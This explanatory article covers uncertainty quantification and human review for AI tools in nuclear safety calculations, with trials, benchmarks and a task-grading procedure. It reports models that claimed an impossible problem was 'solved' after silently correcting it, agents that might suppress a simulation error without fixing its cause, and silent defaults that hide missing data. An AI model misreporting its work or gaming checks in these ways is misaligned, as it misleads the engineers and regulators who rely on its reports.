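# Uncertainty quantification and human review for AI tools in safety-critical engineering calculations

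## What a safety calculation has to show and where AI enters it

Uncertainty quantification means stating how far a calculated number may be from the true one. Engineers need it most where they cannot test the real thing. For example, they cannot break the main coolant pipe of a working reactor to measure how hot the fuel gets. The plant's owner has to calculate the temperature, compare it with a legal limit, and allow for error in the calculation. The other, simpler safeguard is human review, in which a second engineer checks the work.

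Both safeguards were developed for calculations that people set up and physics codes carried out. AI tools now do part of that work. Machine-learning models predict physical quantities, and language models (AI systems that generate text, code or numbers from a prompt) prepare simulations and draft reports. Whether the old safeguards still catch errors depends on where in the calculation the tool is used. The example below comes from nuclear thermal-hydraulics, the study of how coolant carries heat through a plant, because its rules on uncertainty are unusually explicit.

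### One loss-of-coolant analysis, step by step

A loss-of-coolant accident is a hypothetical accident in which a pipe breaks and the reactor loses water faster than its normal make-up system can replace it. US law requires water-cooled power reactors to have an emergency cooling system and a calculation showing that it can cope with such an accident. The requirement is in *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.46), published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The owner has to calculate the effects of enough breaks, of different sizes and in different places, to be sure of including the worst. The largest is a complete break of the biggest pipe, with water pouring from both ends.

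1. The analyst collects the plant data: pipe lengths and diameters, pump characteristics, fuel power, valve timings. Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSAM*, list the usual sources as piping and instrumentation diagrams, design basis documents, material databases and legacy reports. The analyst reconciles them where they disagree and fills gaps with judgment.
2. The analyst writes these data into an input deck, the file that the simulation code reads. It holds geometry, materials, boundary and initial conditions, and solver settings. For a complex system, collecting and transcribing the data can take days to weeks.
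3. A system code such as RELAP5, TRACE or SAM runs the deck. It treats the plant as a network of pipes, pumps, heat exchangers and core channels, and solves the one-dimensional conservation equations for mass, momentum and energy across it. The output is flow, pressure and temperature over the course of the accident.
4. From that output the analyst takes the figures of merit, the few quantities that decide the case. The chief one is peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature that any of the metal tubes around the fuel reaches. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Application ECCS Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2024) adds two more: equivalent cladding reacted, which measures how much of the tube wall has reacted with steam, and oxidation across the whole core.
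5. The analyst compares each figure of merit with its acceptance limit, the value it must not cross. For peak cladding temperature the limit is 2200 °F, or 1204 °C. Oxidation may nowhere exceed 17% of the wall thickness, and the hydrogen from the reaction may not exceed 1% of what the cladding around the fuel could produce if all of it reacted.
6. What remains is the margin. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the central result is 1000 °C and that the uncertainties could push it up to 1120 °C. The margin is then 84 °C and not 204 °C, because it counts from the top of the uncertainty range.

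International teams have applied this chain to a real plant design. In the BEMUSE programme of OECD/NEA, the nuclear agency of the OECD countries, they first computed an experiment at LOFT, the only integral test facility with a nuclear core, and then a large break at Zion, a four-loop pressurized water reactor. There is no measurement of a large break at Zion, so the teams used the LOFT experiment to test best-estimate codes and uncertainty methods against measured data.

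US rules define the "evaluation model" for such an analysis to include the computer programs, the assumptions, the procedure for treating input and output, and the values of the parameters. A wrong pipe diameter in the input file is therefore as much an error in the analysis as a bug in the code. The owner must estimate the effect of any error. An error that shifts the peak cladding temperature by more than 50 °F (28 °C) is considered significant, and the owner must report it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within 30 days. The sizes of separate errors are added regardless of direction, so one of +30 °F and one of −25 °F count as 55 °F and cross the threshold, although the calculated temperature has moved by only 5 °F. The threshold is also useful for judging mistakes made by AI tools, since it marks the size of error that the NRC wants reported quickly.

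### The 1204 °C limit in 2026

The 2200 °F limit was unchanged in the eCFR text of 17 July 2026. On 1 July, the NRC proposed a rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would keep the limit in section 50.46 but let owners follow a new section, 50.46a, instead. The new section would move the number from the regulation into guidance, so an applicant could argue for a higher limit if the fuel justified it.

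The new section would also make what an owner has to show about uncertainty depend on whether a pipe break is larger than a "transition break size". For breaks up to that size, the owner would still have to show with high probability that the criteria hold. For larger breaks, which the NRC considers much less likely, the owner could use a nominal calculation that doesn't account for uncertainty. The complete pipe break in the example above is one of these larger breaks.

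Another proposed section, 50.221, probably matters more for AI. A licensee with an acceptable programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification would no longer need prior NRC review for some changes to its calculation methods. If the NRC adopts this, the plant's own engineers would more often decide whether a new machine-learning model is good enough. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, backed the package at a high level in its letter of 24 July, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), but cautioned that removing prescriptive requirements must not create new safety vulnerabilities.

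Two other rules from the wider overhaul are already final, but neither concerns the cooling limits. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* covers a rule on test data from government reactor programmes, and National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* covers a rule on licensing hearings.

In an earlier attempt to abolish the temperature limit, Ralph O. Meyer petitioned the NRC in 2022 (Federal Register, 2025). According to the NRC's summary, he proposed replacing the limit with a cap on ruptured fuel rods, set at 1% of rods in a small break and 10% in a large one. PRIA's *NRC Says No to Nuclear Cooling Rule Changes, Keeps Status Quo* (2025) reports that the NRC refused. If it had agreed, a machine-learning model validated for peak temperature would have needed validating again, because predicting one figure of merit well is not evidence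 that a model predicts another well.

### Conservative assumptions and best estimates

Section 50.46 gives owners two ways to show that they meet the limit. The older way is to follow Appendix K of the same regulations, which prescribes deliberately pessimistic modelling assumptions. The analyst computes one temperature under these assumptions and compares it with the limit. If the calculation passes, a real accident should be milder than the one calculated. The analyst does not have to state a probability, but nobody knows how pessimistic the answer is, and an assumption that is pessimistic for one quantity can be optimistic for another.

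The other route is best estimate plus uncertainty, in which the analyst models the accident as realistically as possible, compares the model with experiments, identifies the uncertainties in the method and the inputs, and works out how far they could move the result. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach in the nuclear field to the late 1980s. By 2009, the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil used it directly for licensing, while Canada, the Czech Republic and France were working towards that (D'Auria, 2009, *BEMUSE Phase V Report Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis of a LBLOCA*). In a more recent example from the Polytechnic University of Valencia, *U&S analyses in a BWR NPP LB-Loca transient with ATF* combines the TRACE code with DAKOTA, a statistical toolkit,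 to find the spread of peak cladding temperature in a boiling water reactor.

In practice, analyses mix the two traditions. Even a realistic analysis must assume a loss of outside power together with the single equipment failure that has the worst consequences, and it may count only on safety-grade systems. Draft guidance that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed would also base the method on how often the initiating event is expected. It would keep conservative methods for events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years, and allow best-estimate methods, with an evaluation of the key uncertainties, for rarer events down to once in a million reactor-years.

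Best-estimate work relies on a distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from real variation in the system, such as the temperature of the emergency water on the day of the accident, which research cannot determine in advance. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, for example about a heat-transfer coefficient that further experiments could determine. Wu and colleagues point out that a probability distribution suits aleatory uncertainty, but that for epistemic uncertainty analysts can often only state bounds. Many best-estimate studies use distributions for both anyway, which makes the arithmetic easy but treats ignorance about a coefficient as if it were a known frequency.

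The usual end product is a 95/95 statement, meaning that there is at least 95% confidence that at least 95% of the possible outcomes lie below the calculated temperature bound. The outcomes vary because the inputs are uncertain. If the analyst repeatedly drew new plant conditions and model coefficients and ran the code each time, no more than one run in twenty should come out hotter than the bound. The confidence level is needed because the bound comes from a limited number of runs (59 in the simplest scheme). If the analyst repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh draws, at least 19 in 20 of the resulting bounds would be high enough to cover 95% of the possible outcomes. The regulation requires only "a high level of probability", and the NRC's position is that 95% probability meets this requirement.

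Every probability in such a statement is conditional on the code, the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the deck. If the deck contains a wrong pipe diameter, all 59 runs use it. The results then centre on the wrong temperature but scatter much as they would with the right diameter, so the mistake can't be detected from the scatter.

### What AI tools produce and where it goes

AI can enter this chain at almost any step. What matters most is the kind of thing the tool produces.

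Some tools produce a physical prediction. A surrogate model is a fast machine-learning model trained to imitate a slower code or an experiment, such as a neural network trained on 500 TRACE runs that returns a peak cladding temperature in milliseconds. It replaces the system code at step 3, usually because an uncertainty analysis needs more runs than the slow code can deliver. Other models learn from measurements, often of critical heat flux. This is the heat flux at which boiling stops cooling a surface well and its temperature jumps, much as drops of water on a very hot pan float on their own steam instead of boiling away. A model of critical heat flux would run inside the system code and help determine whether the cladding is still well cooled, so an error in it would affect the rest of the physics calculation and, through that, the figure of merit. Wu and colleagues report that an international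 benchmark on predicting critical heat flux, launched in October 2023, drew 47 submissions from 30 institutions in its first phase, and that the second phase is to include a major task on uncertainty.

A physics calculation is uncertain because of its parameters, the measurements behind it, its numerical approximations and the physics it leaves out. Replacing the physics code with a surrogate model trained on the code's runs adds a fifth source of uncertainty, the error from interpolating between those runs, and removes none of the other four.

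Other tools produce an input deck or a complete run. These are agents, language models that can also call tools to open a PDF, write a file, start a simulation or read the error messages. One example is AutoSAM, which writes decks for the SAM code. Agents take over steps 1 and 2 and sometimes start step 3. The system code then runs whatever the deck contains. Abulawi and colleagues note that a closed-source code such as SAM hardly appears in language models' training data, and that models make errors when questioned outside their knowledge. Developers therefore add retrieval, which gives the model passages from a document library to answer from. Before writing a pump into the deck, for instance, the agent looks up the relevant pages of the user guide.

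Retrieval reduces a language model's need to guess, but the model can still do so. A hallucinated number is a value that a language model states as fact although no source or calculation supports it. Suppose no document gives the roughness of a certain pipe, but the deck contains 0.045 mm. Because that is a common textbook value for steel, a reviewer has little reason to question it.

Language models also draft text and tables for safety report chapters, summaries of results, and the documentation that US rules require for every evaluation model. This work comes after step 6, so it cannot change the calculated temperature, but it can misreport it. If a drafted table gives 1102 °C where the output file has 1120 °C, the table overstates the margin by 18 °C. A wrong value in this year's table can also become plant data for the next analysis, because analysts use legacy reports as a source at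 step 1.

### Errors with a distribution and errors without one

The error in a physical prediction can be measured. For example, a model of critical heat flux can be tested on 200 measured points that were left out of its training. Comparing its predictions with the measurements gives 200 errors, with an average and a spread. An engineer can use these errors to build a prediction interval, a range stated to contain the true value with a given probability, such as 2.0 to 2.4 megawatts per square metre with 90% probability. One way to do this is conformal prediction, which sets the width of the interval directly from the errors. If 90% of them are smaller than 0.2, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 0.2, with a small correction for sample size.

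The interval can be tested on further data. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals, so if 180 of 200 new true values fall inside their intervals, coverage is 90%. Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, a weather service's forecasts of a 30% chance of rain are calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with that forecast.

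Such models are not safe by default. A model fitted to minimise its average error will err on the unsafe side roughly half the time unless someone builds in a bias, whereas safety calculations traditionally err on the safe side. The measured errors also hold only for conditions like those in the data. Wu and colleagues count extrapolation beyond the training range among the major concerns. Even inside that range, sparse or noisy data and the randomness of training add error. Still, these are all problems of measurement that more data or better tests can reduce.

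There is no comparable list of errors for an input deck, because nobody has 200 versions of that particular deck with known correct answers. The errors also do not cluster around zero. Most entries are either right or wrong, and a wrong one can be far off. An agent that mistakes inches for millimetres is out by a factor of about 25, and one that reads the neighbouring row of a table enters the closing time of a different valve.

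Analysts can count wrong entries across many decks, but the resulting error rate does not translate directly into an uncertainty in degrees, because the effect of a mistake depends on which entry is wrong. If an agent gets 99.5% of entries right, the deck has 400 entries and the errors are independent, the chance of a flawless deck is 0.995 to the power of 400, or about 13%, and the average deck contains two mistakes. One may be in the name of an output file and another in the diameter of the broken pipe. An analyst could also corrupt entries at random, rerun the code and record the peak cladding temperature to see which entries need the closest check. The results would be a weak basis for an uncertainty interval, because they depend on an assumed error rate for each entry, and those rates change with the model, the prompt and the source document.

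Drafted text has the same character: one wrong digit in a table of 300 correct values is enough.

Human analysts make these mistakes too. Abulawi and colleagues describe input preparation as one of the most error-prone stages, and warn that errors there can propagate into non-conservative margins. Engineers therefore already have terms for the checks used to find them. Verification means checking that a calculation is carried out correctly, for example by adding up the coolant volume in the deck by hand and comparing it with the design value. Validation means checking that the calculation matches reality, as in the comparison with LOFT. An independent check does not use the result, inputs or reasoning being checked, so a language model cannot provide one by rereading its own deck. A colleague can provide one by reading the diameter off the drawing before looking at the deck.

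An AI tool has a human in the loop when a person must examine or approve its output before anyone uses it. For instance, an engineer might sign off a list of extracted dimensions before the agent writes the input deck. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result and look less hard for errors in it, can weaken this review. An engineer who has found fifty extracted dimensions correct may only glance at the fifty-first.

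An engineer can measure a tool's error and carry it through to the margin if there are enough comparable cases with known answers. This can be true even of a language model, since someone who asks it for a thousand heat capacities can score the answers against a handbook, as with any other predictor. Without such cases, someone has to find the wrong entry and correct it, because no allowance for uncertainty in the margin will cover it. Surrogates can have this problem too. If a surrogate learned from a file with a wrong unit in it, held-back points from the same file will not reveal the mistake.

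## How AI tools produce wrong numbers and what those numbers do

A reviewer has to know what wrong entries look like to find them in an input deck or a drafted chapter. A recent trial at Idaho National Laboratory provides several examples. Engineers there had a language model draft part of a nuclear safety analysis, and specialists then reviewed the draft.

### A safety chapter drafted with gpt-4o

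*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The team generated one chapter of a preliminary documented safety analysis, a document that sets out the hazards and safety systems of a US Department of Energy facility as designed. The chapter contained the general description of the plant and the overview of its safety case. The facility was DOME, a former reactor containment building that the laboratory has converted into a test site for reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat. The reactor inside it was a hypothetical, generic high-temperature gas reactor.

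The tool was a pre-release Microsoft product that divided research, writing and review among several agents and retrieved passages from the project's design documents. It ran on gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, because the government cloud that hosted it allowed nothing newer than the gpt-4 series. Its indexing component could read only text, so the draft lacked parameters given in the documents' tables and figures.

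For one section, on the plant's major structures, the team gave the same prompt to two newer chatbots, ChatGPT with gpt-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second (cc/s) at 10 psig, meaning 10 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. Both chatbots reproduced this limit correctly. The gpt-4o tool gave 10,500 cc/s, a figure that no source document supported. The team scored the three texts from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

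| Criterion | Microsoft tool (gpt-4o) | ChatGPT (gpt-5.2) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |

These scores are weak evidence about the models because they cover a single section, and the Microsoft tool differed from the chatbots in how it found and passed on source text as well as in its model. Sinha Roy and colleagues mainly blame gpt-4o, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the retrieval. A text with a top score can also still need checking. Claude's description of the reactor protection system, which the team quotes as a good example, gives two-out-of-four voting logic, which needs four channels, but then lists only three, A, B and C. The fourth may be elsewhere in the plant, or the source documents may disagree,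 but a reviewer should ask about it.

Nuclear safety analysts then read the whole gpt-4o chapter. One objected to a reactor power of 600 megawatts, 30 times what DOME can host, and suspected that the model was generalising from larger gas reactors. The draft also included emergency core cooling and control by boric acid, which belong to other reactor technologies and are not credited in this design. It contained few numerical parameters, repeated material between sections, and still included fragments of prompts and conversations between the agents.

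The team also tested whether retrieval settings affected the output. The tool cuts each document into chunks, measured in tokens (word fragments), and passes the best-matching chunks to the model. The baseline was chunks of 1,200 tokens that overlapped by 180, one neighbouring chunk on each side of a match, at most four chunks per document, and a minimum relevance of 80%. The team changed one setting at a time and read the results:

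- Chunks of 300 tokens gave a detailed account of the reactor building and thin coverage of everything else. Chunks of 600 gave the most technical detail. At 2,400, the text repeated its reactor section almost word for word.
- Without overlap, the text did not reliably reach the later structures. With an overlap of 360 tokens it repeated its opening.
- Without neighbouring chunks the language became generic. With two, it read more smoothly but contained placeholders for missing dimensions.
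- One chunk per document produced template-like text. Eight brought in real detail about subsystems, along with an unfilled "[Facility Name]".
- At 20% relevance, the draft acquired plausible features, such as a secondary control centre, with no clear basis in the documents. At 100% it lost the wind and snow loads that the baseline text had included.

Stricter matching therefore seems to produce fewer inventions but more omissions, though the evidence is thin. The team repeated only the tests on neighbouring chunks, so some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs. They also judged the texts by reading them instead of counting wrong numbers.

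The analysts estimated that, despite its errors, starting from this draft would save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand. This is an expert judgment, since nobody timed the two methods. A draft with a wrong leak limit can still save time if the reviewer finds the mistake, but the estimate gives no figure for how much checking that would take.

The trial may also understate how well a better setup could work. The tool's check for consistency across the document was not working, safety analysts had no part in writing the prompts, and the hypothetical reactor had gaps in its documentation. No earlier document in the same format was available for comparison. The government cloud was due to retire gpt-4o on 31 March 2026, a month after the report came out, so its error rate is of little use for predicting those of newer models. The kinds of error it made are still worth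 knowing because newer models make most of them too.

### Seven kinds of wrong number

The leak limit of 10,500 cc/s is invented. The model may have garbled the correct figure or produced a new one, and the output doesn't show which. A reviewer can catch this kind of error quickly by searching the source documents for the number.

The 600 megawatts looks like a value from a similar but different design. That error was easy to spot, but others are harder. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, gave Claude Opus 4.1 no plant data and asked it to describe a steam generator tube rupture, then analyse how operators might fail to handle it. The model wrote that emergency injection starts at 1,865 psig and that the main steam lines are isolated at 585 psig. They warn that the two setpoints may not belong to the same plant design. A reviewer who checks each one against general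 experience could accept both.

A tool can also misread a table or a unit. Düzkar (2026), in *ThermoQA*, reports a model that needed the enthalpy (heat content) of water at 402 °C and 25.3 megapascals. It interpolated between steam-table values it had memorised and got 1,887 kJ/kg, 27% below the correct value of 2,585.8. Water is near its critical point under these conditions, and its properties change too steeply for rough interpolation. Unit errors can be even larger. A leak limit of 5,500 cc per second becomes 60 times too strict if someone copies it as 5,500 cc per minute.

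Another error is the silent default, in which the model fills a gap with a standard assumption and does not mention it. *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) gives the example of an agent that lacks a page of the operating procedure and writes generic text about operator actions instead of reporting the gap. Hildebrandt bases his list of such failures on experience, not measurement. Defaults can also override information that the user supplied. In Düzkar's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept applying formulas for constant specific heat to gas turbine problems that explicitly called for variable specific heat. Sinha Roy and colleagues count the placeholders in the Idaho drafts as a loss of quality. They are a flaw in a finished document, but in a draft they are better than silent defaults because a visible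 gap prompts someone to look up the value.

AI tools sometimes use a correct value incorrectly in a formula. The work needed to drive a compressor is the ideal work divided by the efficiency, while the work a turbine produces is the ideal work multiplied by the efficiency. Düzkar found that models frequently multiply in the compressor formula instead of dividing. With an ideal work of 100 kJ/kg and an efficiency of 0.8, the correct answer is 125 kJ/kg, but multiplying gives 80 kJ/kg, which is 36% too low. Tracing the 0.8 to its source would not reveal the mistake, because the efficiency itself is correct.

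The most familiar errors are arithmetic slips, such as giving 9,000 divided by 5,500 as 1.46 instead of 1.64. They are also the easiest to prevent, since a calculator or a short program can do the calculation.

The last kind is omission. In the Idaho comparison, gpt-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, and Claude Opus 4.1 skipped the timeline and task analysis that its prescribed method requires. An agent that extracts plant data, such as AutoSAM, can also miss entries, so its measured extraction rate matters. An omission leaves no number to check, so a reviewer needs a separate list of what the document should contain.

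### Two wrong numbers followed to their consequences

The Idaho draft was a trial and did not go into use, but suppose its wrong leak limit of 10,500 cc/s had become the criterion for the building's leak test. If engineers raised the pressure in the building to 10 psig and measured a leak of 9,000 cc/s, the building would pass, even though it was leaking at 1.64 times the true limit of 5,500 cc/s.

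The effect on the public depends on the accident analysis. If the analysis used the correct 5,500 cc/s and the dose outside the building is roughly proportional to the leak rate, the real dose would be 1.64 times the calculated one. It would then be over the limit if the calculated dose was above 61% of that limit. Nobody would find a mistake in the dose calculation, because the calculation is correct for a leak rate that the building no longer meets.

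The second example is an error inside the physics. A heat-transfer coefficient states how much heat passes from each square metre of a surface into the coolant for each degree of temperature difference between them. This film temperature difference is the heat flux divided by the coefficient. At a heat flux of 1 megawatt per square metre and a coefficient of 20,000 W/m²K, it is

1,000,000 / 20,000 = 50 K.

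If an AI tool enters 30,000 instead, the result is 33 K, and the calculated surface temperature is 17 K too low. With the coolant at 300 °C, the calculation gives a surface temperature of 333 °C when the true value is 350 °C. In steady operation, with everything else unchanged, the calculated temperatures of the metal and fuel behind that surface are also about 17 K too low.

An error of this size is below the 28 °C shift in peak cladding temperature that the NRC treats as significant, but the error grows with heat flux and would reach 28 °C at about 1.7 megawatts per square metre.

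As with a wrong pipe diameter in the deck, an uncertainty analysis would probably not correct the result. If the analyst varies the coefficient by 20% in either direction, the range around 30,000 is 24,000 to 36,000, which excludes the true value of 20,000.

The direction of the error matters as much as its size. A coefficient of 15,000 would have overstated the surface temperature by the same 17 K. The plant might have lost some power or paid for another analysis, but it would not have been less safe than the calculation showed.

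### Crashes, odd results and plausible errors

Some errors stop the calculation. If the input deck connects a pipe to a component that doesn't exist, the system code normally ends with an error message. This delays the work but does little harm, provided that someone corrects the cause. That correction is less certain when an agent handles the error. In a February 2026 article by Texas A&M Engineering, Zavier Ndum Ndum, a doctoral student who builds such tools, describes agents that diagnose a failed run and try to resolve the error themselves. Such an agent might restore the correct connection, but it might instead make a change that only removes the error message. The run would then finish with a wrong result, because the code can accept a deck that is incorrect.

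Other errors let the calculation finish but look odd to someone who knows the plant, such as boric acid control in a gas reactor or 600 megawatts in a 20-megawatt facility. Whether anyone notices them depends on who reads the document. The project team that generated the Idaho chapter was not made up of nuclear safety specialists, and it took specialists to point out these errors.

The most dangerous errors are plausible and make the margin look larger than it is. A leak limit of 10,500 cc/s and a heat-transfer coefficient of 30,000 both have the right unit and order of magnitude, so neither would surprise a reader who did not have the source open.

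Errors that make a plant look safer than it is are likely to accumulate even if AI tools err equally often in both directions, because engineers investigate a calculation that fails its limit more thoroughly than one that passes. In an invented example, an analysis contains ten errors that shrink the margin and ten that enlarge it. If reviewers find eight of the first group and three of the second, nine errors remain, and seven of them make the plant look safer than it is. The same uneven review affects human errors.

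### Measured accuracy in other engineering fields

No comparable test counts wrong numbers across many nuclear safety documents. Other engineering fields have tests with known answers, including four from 2026.

In March 2026, Düzkar tested six models on 293 thermodynamics questions, ranging from looking up steam properties to analysing whole power cycles. An answer counted as correct if it was within about 2% of the reference value. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.1%, GPT-5.4 93.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92.5%. Multi-step questions allowed partial credit, so these scores are not the share of questions answered entirely correctly.

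The averages also hide weak spots. On questions about individual components, the models scored 75% to 98% when the fluid was water but only 44% to 63% for the refrigerant R-134a. Düzkar attributes this to training data that contain many steam tables and little about refrigerants. The refrigerant set had only ten questions, and most concerned compressors, on which the models did poorly anyway, so the fluid alone may not explain the gap. Still, a good score on water reactors would be poor evidence of accuracy on reactors cooled by molten salt or helium, because less property data has been published for those coolants.

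Calculations for the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles were harder. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) tested models on 420 problems from a graduate textbook. The best model, gpt-5.2, came within 1% of the reference answer on 51.9% of problems and within 10% on another 29.0%. On 9.3%, it was off by at least 50% or gave no usable answer. Claude Opus 4.5 always returned an answer, but 19.3% of its answers fell into that worst group. gpt-5.2 gave the right units in 87.6% of cases.

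Zheng and colleagues also tried to find out why models failed. They gave two models a calculator, and another AI model scored the quality of their working on a 100-point scale. The score rose by 2.1 points for gpt-5.2 and 2.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their choice of formula did not improve. A one-page formula sheet helped the weaker model more, raising its score by 5.0 points. Choosing the wrong equation therefore seems to be a bigger problem than miscalculating. This finding is plausible, but the exact point gains should be treated with caution, because a comparison with a human expert on 62 items showed that the AI scorer was slightly lenient on numerical accuracy.

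Both tests used well-posed problems. Real plant documents contradict each other, and a tool has to notice when they do. Yang and Wang (2026) tested this in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* with 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and a flawed one, in which a changed value or assumption made the situation physically impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. The loads lift the left end by 3.49 mm. In the flawed version, a gauge shows the same end moving 2.84 mm downward.

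Models could answer "solved" or "cannot solve", and were not warned that the problems might be flawed. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 7, although it solved more of the ordinary problems than GPT-5.5, which rejected 28. A model's skill at calculating is evidently a poor predictor of whether it will reject bad data.

Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected version and still reported the original as solved. In the beam problem, Fable 5.1 noted that the gauge reading was inconsistent, disregarded it and returned the solution with the end lifted. An engineer who reads the whole reply can see this, but a program that reads only the status will miss it. In five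 of the 11 cases, the correction appeared only in the prose. In a plant, the contradictory gauge reading might be the most important information in the problem, because it could mean that the support differs from the drawing.

Eight of the 12 failures came from the beam problems, so the rate may not apply to other kinds of contradiction. The rate also varied between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in a repeat that started about a day after the first collection. Yang and Wang could not determine whether the provider had changed the model or the model simply varies that much. When they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" in the prompt and asked for the type of defect, Opus 5 rejected all 30. However, the same change made three of the four retested models worse at solving the valid problems.

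A fourth test shows that an average error can hide large differences between types of problem. In *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) asked six models for only a numerical answer to equations that normally need iteration. The average error across all 100 problems was about 100%. Most of it came from 16 diode circuits with an average error of about 510%, while pipe friction factors were off by 8%. The study also reported that a conventional equation solver had an advantage over the models, but this result is unreliable because the solver's stopping rule used the known answer, which an engineer would not have.

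In the main tests of all four studies, the models calculated without tools. An agent that looks up steam properties in software and leaves the arithmetic to a program should avoid many of these errors. It would still have to choose the right equation and notice contradictory data. Yang and Wang point out that nobody has yet tested whether their results apply to agents that can call a solver.

### Sleipner A and the record so far

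Even without AI, a plausible wrong number can pass review and lead to the loss of a structure, as happened with Sleipner A, a gas platform for the Norwegian part of the North Sea. The platform was designed to stand on a hollow concrete base. In August 1991, engineers were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger in a controlled test when a cell wall failed. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank. The people on board escaped, but the loss was about 700 million US dollars.

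SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, investigated the accident. The designers had used a finite-element program, which divides a structure into small blocks and calculates the forces in each. The blocks were too large around the walls between the cells, so the analysis underestimated the shear forces there by 47%, and the designers made the walls too weak. Poorly anchored reinforcement also contributed to the failure. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted that the walls would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual depth of about 65 metres.

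The method used for Sleipner A could have given the right answer, but people set up the model incorrectly. The model produced a believable force that was too low, which made the error unsafe, and the project's checks did not catch it. An agent that writes an input deck can make the same kind of mistake, for instance by dividing a core channel into too few segments. Sleipner A shows that a respected code and a formal review are not sufficient protection, though it provides no evidence of how often AI tools make such mistakes.

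None of the studies in this section reports an AI-generated number that caused an accident or led a regulator to reject a submission. All the AI errors they describe come from tests and trial drafts. But none of the studies set out to look for such cases, so whether any have occurred remains an open question, and the lack of reported cases is weak evidence for either side in the dispute over banning AI from licensing. Cases could also be hard to recognise. If an engineer copies a wrong value from a chatbot into an input deck without recording its source, an investigator will find the wrong input and probably attribute it to human error.

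## Deciding whether to use AI and for which tasks

Without a record of real failures, engineers can't learn from experience which uses of AI are safe enough. They can still judge a task in advance by assuming the tool has returned a wrong but plausible answer and working out what would happen next.

### Three questions about a wrong answer

1. How much does the decision depend on the output? Dependence is low if the output only leads an engineer to something that he or she then reads or recalculates. It is medium if the engineer rewrites the output or weighs it against other evidence, and high if the output goes into the calculation or document as it stands.
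2. How bad would a wrong output be? Harm is low if the mistake costs only time, medium if it misleads readers or forces rework, and high if it could move a figure of merit or a plant limit in the unsafe direction.
3. How likely is another check to find the mistake? Only checks that will definitely take place count. Detection is likely if the checker works from the source document or uses a second method, and unlikely if the checker only reads the output to see whether it looks reasonable.

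If a mistake would cause little harm, the engineer can use the tool with ordinary care. If the harm would be medium or high and an existing check would probably find the mistake, the engineer can use the tool as long as someone records that the check was done. If there is no such check, the engineer has to add one or make the decision depend less on the output. If neither is practical, people should do the task themselves.

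The grade applies to one use of a tool. A chatbot may be acceptable for finding a pump curve in the plant's documents but unacceptable for supplying one from memory. The engineer should regrade the use when the model, the prompt or the source documents change.

The third question matters as much as the tool's accuracy. If a deck has n entries, each is wrong with probability p, and the check finds a share d of the mistakes, the average number of mistakes left is

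n × p × (1 − d).

The 400-entry deck from the earlier example starts with two mistakes on average. A check that finds half of them leaves one on average, and about 63% of decks still contain at least one. A check that finds 90% leaves 0.2 on average, and about 18% of decks still contain at least one. Improving the check from 50% to 90% therefore helps as much as switching to a tool with a fifth of the error rate. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and equally easy to find. This is optimistic because plausible mistakes are the hardest to find.

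An AI tool saves time only if running it and checking its output take less time than doing the task by hand and checking the result as usual. Opening a cited page takes a minute, but comparing 400 deck entries with the drawings may take nearly as long as typing them in.

### The procedure applied to four tasks

Two of the four tasks below need two rows each, because the grade depends on how the engineer uses the output.

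| Task | Dependence | Harm if wrong | Detection by existing checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching documents for a passage that the engineer then reads | Low | Usually low | Likely | Use |
| Searching documents to show that something is absent | High | Up to high | Unlikely | Do not rely on it alone |
| Drafting a system description | Medium | Medium for prose, high for limits and setpoints | Uncertain | Use, and check every number and the list of contents |
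| Building an input deck | High | High | Likely for crashes, unlikely for plausible values | Use only with an added independent check |
| Critical heat flux from a language model's memory | High | High | Unlikely | Do not use |
| Critical heat flux from a model tested on measurements | High | High | Tests show the size of typical errors | Use within the tested range, with an uncertainty |

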